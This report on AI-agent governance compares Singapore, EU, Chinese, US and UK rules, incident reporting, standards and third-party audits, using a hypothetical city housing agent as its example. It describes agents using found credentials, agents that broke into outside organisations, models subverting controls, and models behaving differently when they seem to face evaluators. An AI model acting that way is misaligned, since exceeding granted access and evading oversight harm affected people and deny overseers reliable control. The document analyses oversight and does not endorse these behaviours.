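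Guidance can still have legal effects. If a city copies it into a contract, the supplier has to follow it. Where negligence depends on reasonable care, a court may also ask why an organisation ignored precautions that its own government had published.

### How the documents divide the work

| Document | Model developer | Agent builder | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Duties that the deployer sets by contract | Duties that the deployer sets by contract | Accountable for the agent; divides tasks among its staff | Uses the agent within the limits explained |
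| Six-agency guidance | Secure design | Identity, fixed limits, approved tools | Isolation, short-lived credentials, monitoring | Approves high-stakes actions |
| China's Opinions | Encouraged to follow standards | Platform rules and agreements that define each side's duties | The same, as a service provider | Keeps the right to know and the final say |
| US October practices | All ten practices during training and testing | The same, if it tests highly capable agents | Practices may also apply | None |
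| EU AI Act | Documents the model; manages systemic risk where it exists | Meets the high-risk requirements, as "provider" | Follows the instructions, oversees and monitors | Can ask for an explanation of some decisions |

Suppose one company trains the housing agent's model, a second builds the harness, a third supplies the payment tool and the city connects them. After the payment company rewrites its tool's description, the agent starts choosing a different refund function and sends 40 residents someone else's money. Each company can show that its own part worked as documented.

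Under Singapore's approach, the city is responsible to the residents and then tries to recover its losses from its suppliers. It can recover only what its contracts allow. The city probably has a contract with the agent's builder but perhaps none with the company that trained the model, and a standard software contract caps what the supplier has to pay. A bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small city usually can't.

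The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems by requiring the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. Much agent software is open source, so the exemption could cover a large part of a typical harness.

Regulators have defined duties much more precisely within a single company than across several. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires its signatories to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for allocating them. No framework does the same for a chain of companies, where no company has authority over all the others.

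Liability law fills part of the gap after harm has occurred. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer of the product or of a defective component without proving negligence. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a family that lost its place in the queue for a flat.

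### How an agent falls under the AI Act

The AI Act has no category for agents. In the help desk reply *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model sufficient to cover them. It calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary" and says the AI Office, its enforcement body for the most capable models, may develop further strategies.

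Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition of an AI system might not capture an agent's autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The definition refers to "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" and does not mention actions. The Commission's reading still seems better, because "such as" introduces examples rather than a complete list, and an agent that pays a refund has first produced a decision to pay it.

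**Rules for the model.** Most agents contain a general-purpose model. The company that offers that model in the EU, not the housing office, must document it and give information to companies that build on it. If the model poses "systemic risk", the company must also assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, based on factors that include its autonomy and tool use.

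**Rules for high-risk uses.** A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, or because its use is listed in Annex III. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, and the Act's recitals mention housing assistance. An AI agent that assesses or ranks housing applicants would therefore almost certainly be high-risk.

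The same agent could fall outside the category if its task were narrower. The Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks that don't materially influence a decision, unless the system profiles people. An agent that only lists missing documents has a good claim to this exemption. Refunding a fee that was paid twice is not an eligibility decision.

Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid the high-risk classification. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines assess linked systems as a whole, including agents that coordinate their actions, if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The housing office might separate the agent that reads documents from the one that sends letters, which is good security practice, but the two would still be one high-risk system.

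Few duties under the Act apply to an agent that falls under neither set of special rules, such as one that answers questions about bus times and runs on a small model. The bans in Article 5 still apply, including those on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Since 2 August 2026, people must also be told that they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent technology, notes that the Commission uses agents as an example in its guidance on this duty and expects the notice at the start of the first interaction.

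Other EU laws apply alongside the AI Act, and the law firm Steptoe describes these instruments as layered and overlapping. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, finds that the EU's digital rules cover AI agents only partly. It gives the example of the Digital Markets Act, which has no clear category for them.

### Agents without a fixed use

Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. This test suits a system built to analyse X-rays, but it is harder to apply to a general office agent, whose purpose is set later, when a user types a request.

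The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposes treating an agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its purpose then includes those uses. Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if, for example, the advertising shows the agent sorting job applications.

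A provider that wants to avoid the high-risk duties therefore has to exclude such uses clearly and everywhere. If the city then uses the agent to assess housing applicants anyway, it changes the intended purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25. Its duties then include risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the requirements. The original company would normally have to help by supplying information, but it does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

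So some party is always legally responsible, but that party may be unable to meet its obligations. For example, a city can't document how a model was trained if the developer won't tell it. In practice, the rule is most useful as a reason to buy an agent whose maker accepts the intended use in writing.

The draft guidelines leave open whether a single request can change a system's intended purpose, for example if the city buys the agent to draft letters and a clerk asks it to rank 30 applicants by need. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle this. Meanwhile, a provider can make its exclusion of such uses more convincing by enforcing it in the harness, for instance by refusing to connect the agent to eligibility records. The draft guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

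### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components and regulated products. The harmonised standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

Existing systems may have longer to comply. Under the transitional rules, the high-risk duties apply to an older system only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. This rewards a city for launching early and then changing little. Putting a new model in the same harness may count as a significant change, and it often should, judging by how much behaviour can differ between models.

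Some deployers of Annex III systems, including public bodies, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using the systems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that this duty applies from 2 December 2027 and that the Commission has published a draft template, open for comment until 15 January 2027. The housing office will have to send its results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment if relevant facts change. Among the Act's duties, this is the closest to the risk assessment that Singapore recommends.

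The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before that date.

### Which incidents organisations must report

The October practices ask companies to notify governments of control incidents voluntarily. Several laws make some reports compulsory, but each has its own trigger.

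| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model provider, to the AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | System provider, to a national authority | Death, serious harm, disrupted critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights duties | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most far-reaching cases |
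| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisation responsible for the data | Data breach likely to put people at risk | 72 hours |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models, to the state | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| China's cybersecurity reporting measures | Network operators | Larger cybersecurity incidents | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

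Suppose the housing agent finds a supervisor's password and uses it to open 500 residents' files. This is a control incident under the US definition. California's law wouldn't require a report, because it covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems could apply once the postponed rules take effect, if the access breached fundamental rights law. Only the GDPR, which dates from 2016 and has no provision for agents, clearly sets a deadline for a European city now. The city would probably have to report within three days.

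A near miss triggers none of these duties. If an unrelated error had stopped the agent before it logged in, the city could have kept the event private, and other cities with the same agent would have learned nothing from it.

### The first European enforcement

The AI Office has already used its powers over models. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during the summer, both companies voluntarily handed over documents. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, where in the EU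 they had effects, and what the companies had changed.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the disputed legal question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers quoted by Constantin say that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. The Act does exclude research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company can argue that it meant to test in a closed environment, and the organisation whose systems the agent entered can reply that its systems were real. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court may have to decide between them.

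If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules would be weakest during the training and testing that the October practices mainly address.

### The status of China's documents

China's Implementation Opinions direct cyberspace authorities and sector regulators to decide which uses to allow in sensitive fields. They also direct officials to "explore" registration platforms and "encourage" industry rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) describes the Opinions as a concrete measure for carrying out the State Council's broader "AI+" policy.

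The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *China* shows that the authorities adopted the Opinions on 8 May, with no later entry into force. Some industry commentary says the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026, but it confuses them with the interim measures on AI services that imitate human personality. *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic Information Daily, 2026) confirms that those measures took effect on 15 July. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reported that date in April, when the regulator released the measures.

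The two documents also differ in form. The interim measures are ministerial order No. 21, with articles and an effective date, as the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation shows. They apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude services without it, such as customer service. The housing agent would be outside their scope unless the city gave it a personality and encouraged lonely applicants to keep talking to it.

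Within six months, the Opinions led to one voluntary agreement and probably influenced a stricter rule. On 4 November, 20 organisations, including Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei, published a self-discipline pact with eight commitments on matters such as security and users' rights. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) describes the pact as carrying out the Opinions' call for industry self-regulation. The founding members promise to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public.

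Two days later, the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with pre-installed agents. Such devices already need a licence to connect to the telecom network. Under the notice, their makers must also test whether the agent works properly with the device, according to 每经网's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). They must keep the product consistent with the licensed version and report major changes to the ministry. Xinhua adds that makers need a plan for online upgrades, which experts assess before users receive them. 东方财富网's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026) reports that developers must list compatible devices in the product's settings.

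This is a binding condition for selling a product, and it addresses changes after approval more directly than most agent frameworks do. But it applies only to consumer devices, so a housing agent on a city's server would not need the licence.

Framework 3.0 is voluntary. In the television interview published by 杭州网, the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls it guidance and expects companies that follow it to earn more trust from customers. Wen also says regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. This could matter a good deal when a regulator investigates a data leak under China's cybersecurity or privacy laws, because the regulator needs some idea of what adequate protection looks like and the framework is an obvious source. A company that ignored the framework might not be punished for that, but it would have to explain why its own precautions were as good.

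China does not yet have a general AI law. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation, according to the policy summary *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

### Existing law behind voluntary frameworks

Singapore's framework creates no new offences, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their AI agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* emphasises. That accountability comes from ordinary law. For example, if a private landlord's AI agent promises a tenant a lower rent, contract law governs the dispute. Financial companies can also expect closer supervision, because Singapore's proposed AI risk guidelines for the sector cover agents.

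In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The same reasoning would apply more strongly to an agent, because the organisation has given it the power to act.

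In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, treats an agent much like an employee in its guidance. A business is responsible for what its agent tells customers, even if another company built the agent. The authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, holds organisations responsible for the personal data their agents handle. A 2025 reform allows significant decisions to be made without human involvement in more cases, but people must be able to learn about the decision, contest it and get a person to intervene. A housing office that let its agent refuse applications would have to give applicants these safeguards.

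The United States has no general federal law on AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. If a supplier promised that its agent never opened files without permission, knowing that it did, the commission could treat the promise as deceptive. But it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the act, so its main tool is an order that the company must obey from then on.

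State laws partly fill the gap. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. That argument would be most tempting when an agent does something nobody instructed it to do. The rule doesn't decide which company pays, and defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm.

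All of these laws work mainly after something has gone wrong, and only if a victim or regulator knows what happened. An applicant who is refused may never learn that an agent misread her payslip. Existing law is therefore better at assigning blame for visible harm than at making deployers guard against hidden mistakes.

### Binding rules or guidance

The European investigation is good evidence for binding rules. Two leading companies cooperated voluntarily, but the AI Office still found their documents inadequate. Without legal powers, it could only have accepted the documents or asked again.

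Supporters also argue that market pressure works poorly when the people at risk are not customers. A city can negotiate with its supplier, but the Indian organisations whose systems other companies' agents entered had no relationship with those companies and no chance to demand precautions.

Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have called on the EU, in an open letter described by Uuk, to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They concede that the present law is weak in one respect, because its most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want regulators to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. A unit of 36 people can't do much of this checking for every advanced model, so a binding rule may change little without more staff.

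The main argument for guidance is speed. Singapore revised its framework after four months, adding risk factors that the first version had missed. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for a high-risk housing agent will begin 40 months later at the earliest, because legislators postponed them from August 2026. Some companies had already spent money preparing for the original date.

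Binding rules can also lock in the wrong control. If a 2025 law had required a person to approve every action of an agent, companies would now have to use a control that caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The six agencies describe security standards for agents as immature. This is a serious reason to leave technical details to documents that experts can revise quickly.

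Uncertainty about which control works best is a weaker argument against duties that don't depend on the answer. A regulator can require a company to report serious incidents, keep usable logs, and tell deployers when it changes a model without knowing the best defence against prompt injection. These duties would also produce the evidence needed to write better technical rules. The law now requires them only in certain sectors, for certain models or after certain kinds of harm, so a city that wants them for its AI housing agent usually has to negotiate for them.

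## Technical standards, certification and outside audit

Negotiating is easier if the contract can refer to a published standard. The city could ask for an agent that meets the standard, with proof from someone other than the seller, instead of drafting its own clauses on access, logs and updates. Much of the standards work on agents is still in draft, so for now a buyer has to combine general certificates with its own tests.

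### Turning advice into a result

The six cybersecurity agencies advise least privilege, but an assessor can't check whether the housing agent follows that advice, because it doesn't define how much access the agent needs. A standard turns advice into requirements, usually worded with "shall", that an outsider can check. One requirement for the housing agent might be, "The agent's credentials shall open only the case in progress and shall expire within ten minutes."

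The assessor then reads the settings of the access service, compares them with a month of logs, and uses the agent's credentials to try to open a neighbour's file. If the attempt fails and the logs match the settings, she records that this version of the agent met the requirement.

An auditor reports the result as a certificate or an audit report. A certificate states that a product or organisation met a named standard, and is valid for a fixed period. An audit report gives the auditor's opinion on particular controls and lists the scope of the work and any exceptions. Many technology buyers know the SOC 2 report, in which accountants examine a supplier's controls over security and related matters, often over several months. Reports take longer to read than certificates, but they show the buyer what the auditor did not examine.

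### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. To earn a certificate, an organisation needs an AI policy, named roles, a method for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits, and a way to correct problems found in those audits. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. In July 2025, ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the certifiers.

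An assessor visiting the housing agent's supplier would ask whether it had a procedure for testing new models and whether staff had followed it, but would not usually measure how often the agent refunds the wrong person. Suppliers also set their own risk criteria, so one that tolerates one wrong refund in 100 could hold the same certificate as one that tolerates one in 10,000. The certificate covers only the part of the business that the supplier submitted for assessment, which may not include the product on sale.

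A manufacturer can pass an audit of its quality system and still sell a defective product. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier had no general duty to test the devices or inspect without notice, though it had to act on signs that something was wrong.

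Testing a particular agent fills part of this gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new offering from the American accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes technical tests and quarterly retesting. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the idea. The combination still makes sense, because the tests show how the agent behaved when tested and the examination of controls gives some idea of whether the supplier would notice if that behaviour changed later.

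### Standards work on agents

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, with three pillars. Under the first, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards. The second supports open protocols that let agents from different makers work together, with the National Science Foundation investing in the security of open-source projects. The third pays for research into agent identity and for security evaluations, which NIST hopes will also help buyers compare products.

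Most of the early work was collecting opinions. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set a March deadline for comments on agent security, and listening sessions on obstacles in particular sectors were to start in April. NIST's main documents on agents since then are the workshop report, the October practices and a draft taxonomy of attacks, none of which is a test that an agent can pass or fail.

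The draft taxonomy, SP 2400-102e2026, came out on 9 November. It covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. This edition concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. NIST wants the shared vocabulary to inform later standards and practice guides. Shared terms also help buyers compare laboratories' results, which they can't do if one laboratory counts a poisoned tool description as prompt injection and another counts it as a supply-chain attack.

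NIST's proposed control overlays should be easier to audit against, because auditors of federal systems already work from the catalogue they are based on and could adopt them without learning a new method. That catalogue, SP 800-53, contains more than 1,000 security and privacy controls, from which US federal agencies have to select. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. For example, it could specify how the control for least privilege applies to an agent's tools. In a concept paper of August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and systems of several agents.

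Voluntary standards can also spread through purchasing. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to comment early on NIST's agent work, before the results influence procurement requirements and supervision.

European standards would have a more direct legal effect. Once the European Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. The first draft to reach public enquiry, in October 2025, was prEN 18286 on quality management. It differs from ISO/IEC 42001, which lets an organisation manage AI towards its own objectives, because the Act is concerned with product safety and people's rights. Even once the standards are finished, the housing agent would not normally need an outside check, because the Act lets suppliers of most Annex III systems assess their own systems.

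In January 2026, ETSI, a European standards body for communications technology, announced a finished security standard for AI models and systems, EN 304 223. The standard applies to AI in general, but it covers systems from design through retirement, a stage that most agent frameworks omit.

ISO gives its committees 18 to 36 months to write a standard. Even on the shortest schedule, a committee that began work on a standard for AI agents in January 2026, when Singapore launched its framework, would finish in July 2027.

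| Document | Stage | Could an assessor use it on the housing agent? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published December 2023 | Only on the organisation's management process |
| NIST control overlays | Concept paper August 2025 | Yes, once NIST completes the agent overlays |
| prEN 18286, for the EU AI Act | Public enquiry opened October 2025 | On the supplier's quality system |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Announced January 2026 | Yes, for general AI security |
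| NIST SP 2400-102e2026 | Draft November 2026, open for comment until 18 December | Only as a vocabulary for attacks |
| AIUC-1 | In use, with quarterly retests | Yes |

### The White House Accord

The largest AI developers have promised to hire auditors, although there is no agreed standard for the audits yet. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page accord creates no legal duties, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), though President Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

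On 3 December, the companies set deadlines for the accord's four layers. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer | Its task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from entering other systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
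| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | In place by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and see that the company acts on them | Companies aim for a first meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. For January, the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Each company will have rules in place, but the rules need not be public or the same across companies. An auditor who checks a company against its own rules faces the same limit as an ISO/IEC 42001 assessor, because one company may have set much lower standards than another.

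Desai also notes that the accord doesn't say who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. O'Brien and Miller reported a similar gap in 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Some of those commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would do the auditing.

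The government has a separate arrangement for reviewing advanced models before release, and its criteria are secret. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only selected companies would know the details. There may be security reasons for hiding particular tests, but a buyer can't interpret a pass without knowing at least what the reviewers looked for.

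For the housing office, the accord's main limitation is that it covers only companies that train the most advanced models. A supplier that puts one of those models into a harness and connects it to a payment system has made no commitments under the accord, even if the model's developer passes its audit.

### What auditors may see and publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have explained in more detail than the accord's text how outsiders will work. Both use embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to non-public material. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release, when some of the worst problems may already have occurred during training or use inside the company. Apollo does this kind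 of work and so benefits if companies agree, but its argument still fits the focus of the October practices.

Anthropic has started giving what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). For an earlier review, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A later review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, also drew on an earlier version of an Anthropic report that contained five passages missing from the public version.

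OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone could tell. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements.

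Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators. Depending on the assessment, evaluators can get unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal weakens readers' ability to judge the report.

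A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns in conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from a gap in the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and how it affects Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means that Apollo can report some failures only if the logs are good enough to show them.

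OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the pilot falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive discussion. This is a problem because auditors need to be able to meet employees who have complaints about a control without a manager knowing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet. Mowshowitz seems right that the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but not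 Altman's promise.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because attackers could use a published report to exploit them before they are fixed. It is harder to justify for findings about weak management, which nobody can exploit in the same way.

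### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally, but personal ties can also influence them. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he also expects auditors who share an office with staff to befriend them and find it difficult to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". An auditor who talks to more staff learns more but risks growing closer to them. Rotating the teams would reduce this risk, though each new team would know less about the company.

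There are few qualified evaluators, which makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before hiring it, and that Goodfire declined. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have faced attacks over their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. A wider choice of evaluators would make results easier to trust for people who don't share the movement's beliefs, though holding them doesn't invalidate an evaluator's findings.

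Deep access also makes evaluators worth attacking. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Someone stole a key for public models, and someone later probed its public systems. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information. It has raised around $71 million in commitments, so it can presumably afford better protection than most small evaluators. METR's role has also changed. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything.

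Experience in other fields suggests that who pays the auditor matters a great deal. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to study audits of 473 industrial plants. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

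Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Unlike the plants there, AI developers have reputations to protect, as do evaluators such as METR. Still, the six signatories could remedy the problem by paying into a common fund and letting a body they don't control assign the evaluators, which would cost little by the industry's standards.

Certification has a mixed record in other fields. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel found that American workplaces had about a fifth fewer injuries and illnesses after being certified to OHSAS 18001, a safety management standard. A management standard can therefore improve results, at least where injuries are visible and employers have to count them. But in 2011 the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with the TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without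 it. The seal was easy to get, so it attracted sites that needed to look respectable.

The same could happen in a market for agent certificates if suppliers can choose the most lenient assessor. An opinion piece by a working auditor, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), calls for rules under the accord partly because careless competitors can undercut auditors who do the job properly. The housing office has seen none of the assessor's work, so it would probably choose the cheaper certified agent.

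### Agents that change every month

Suppose the supplier replaces the housing agent's model on the first of each month and an assessor tests the agent each quarter. The city would use a tested version for one month in three, and for the other two the certificate would refer to a version that had already been replaced. Over the three-year life of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the city would use 36 versions.

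How long a standard stays useful depends on what it specifies. A fixed list of attacks goes out of date quickly, as the American red-team tests showed. A requirement to have skilled people attack each new version lasts longer, because the testers can change their methods without a change to the standard. Limits set outside the model also last longer. For example, "The refund tool shall pay only the original payer" means the same thing for every model, and a script can check it after each update.

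Reference documents can be kept reasonably current. NIST published the previous edition of its attack taxonomy in March 2025 and the new draft 20 months later. Annual revision would be difficult for formal standards because companies need time to adopt them.

Researchers haven't yet worked out some of what auditors need. Transluce found in August that models answered somewhat differently depending on who the user seemed to be, and tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The average effect was small, but newer models' written reasoning no longer showed that they had recognized the user, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this. A model could therefore behave better with an auditor working inside the company than with other users.

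The housing office can address part of the timing problem in its contract. The certificate should name the model, the harness and the tools, and lapse when any of them changes in a way that could affect refunds or residents' files. With monthly updates, that could mean 12 outside tests a year instead of four, which a small supplier may be unable to afford. The city might therefore rerun the tests itself for most updates and require an outside tester only when the agent gains a new power, such as access to the payment system.

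## Whether organisations follow the frameworks

A city can promise to rerun its tests after every update and then stop when the backlog grows. A framework reduces harm only if four things happen in turn:

1. Organisations adopt it. The housing office writes into its policy that an agent gets only the access its task requires.
2. They carry out its controls. Someone limits the agent's token to one case.
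3. The controls behave as intended. The records system refuses when the agent asks for a neighbour's file.
4. Harm falls compared with what would otherwise have happened. Fewer residents have their payslips exposed than if the city had never read the framework.

Suppose 80% of cities adopt a framework, half of those install the controls properly, and the controls work in 70% of those. Working controls would then be in place in 28% of all cities (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7), and some of those cities would have installed the same controls without the framework. Most studies of practice cover adoption and installation.

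### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Seven researchers used public sources to fill in 45 fields of information about each agent, and invited the developers to correct the entries. Just under a quarter of the developers replied, and only four made substantive comments.

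Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, making 240 safety fields across the whole set. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them. The gaps were largest for enterprise platforms, which a housing office would probably use to build its agent. On those platforms, 66% of safety fields were empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

| What the public record shows | Agents, out of 30 | Step it bears on |
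|---|---|---|
| A safety framework, usually the developer's own | 15 | Adoption |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 | Carrying out controls |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 | Carrying out controls |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 | Whether controls work |
| Testing by a third party | 3 | Whether controls work |

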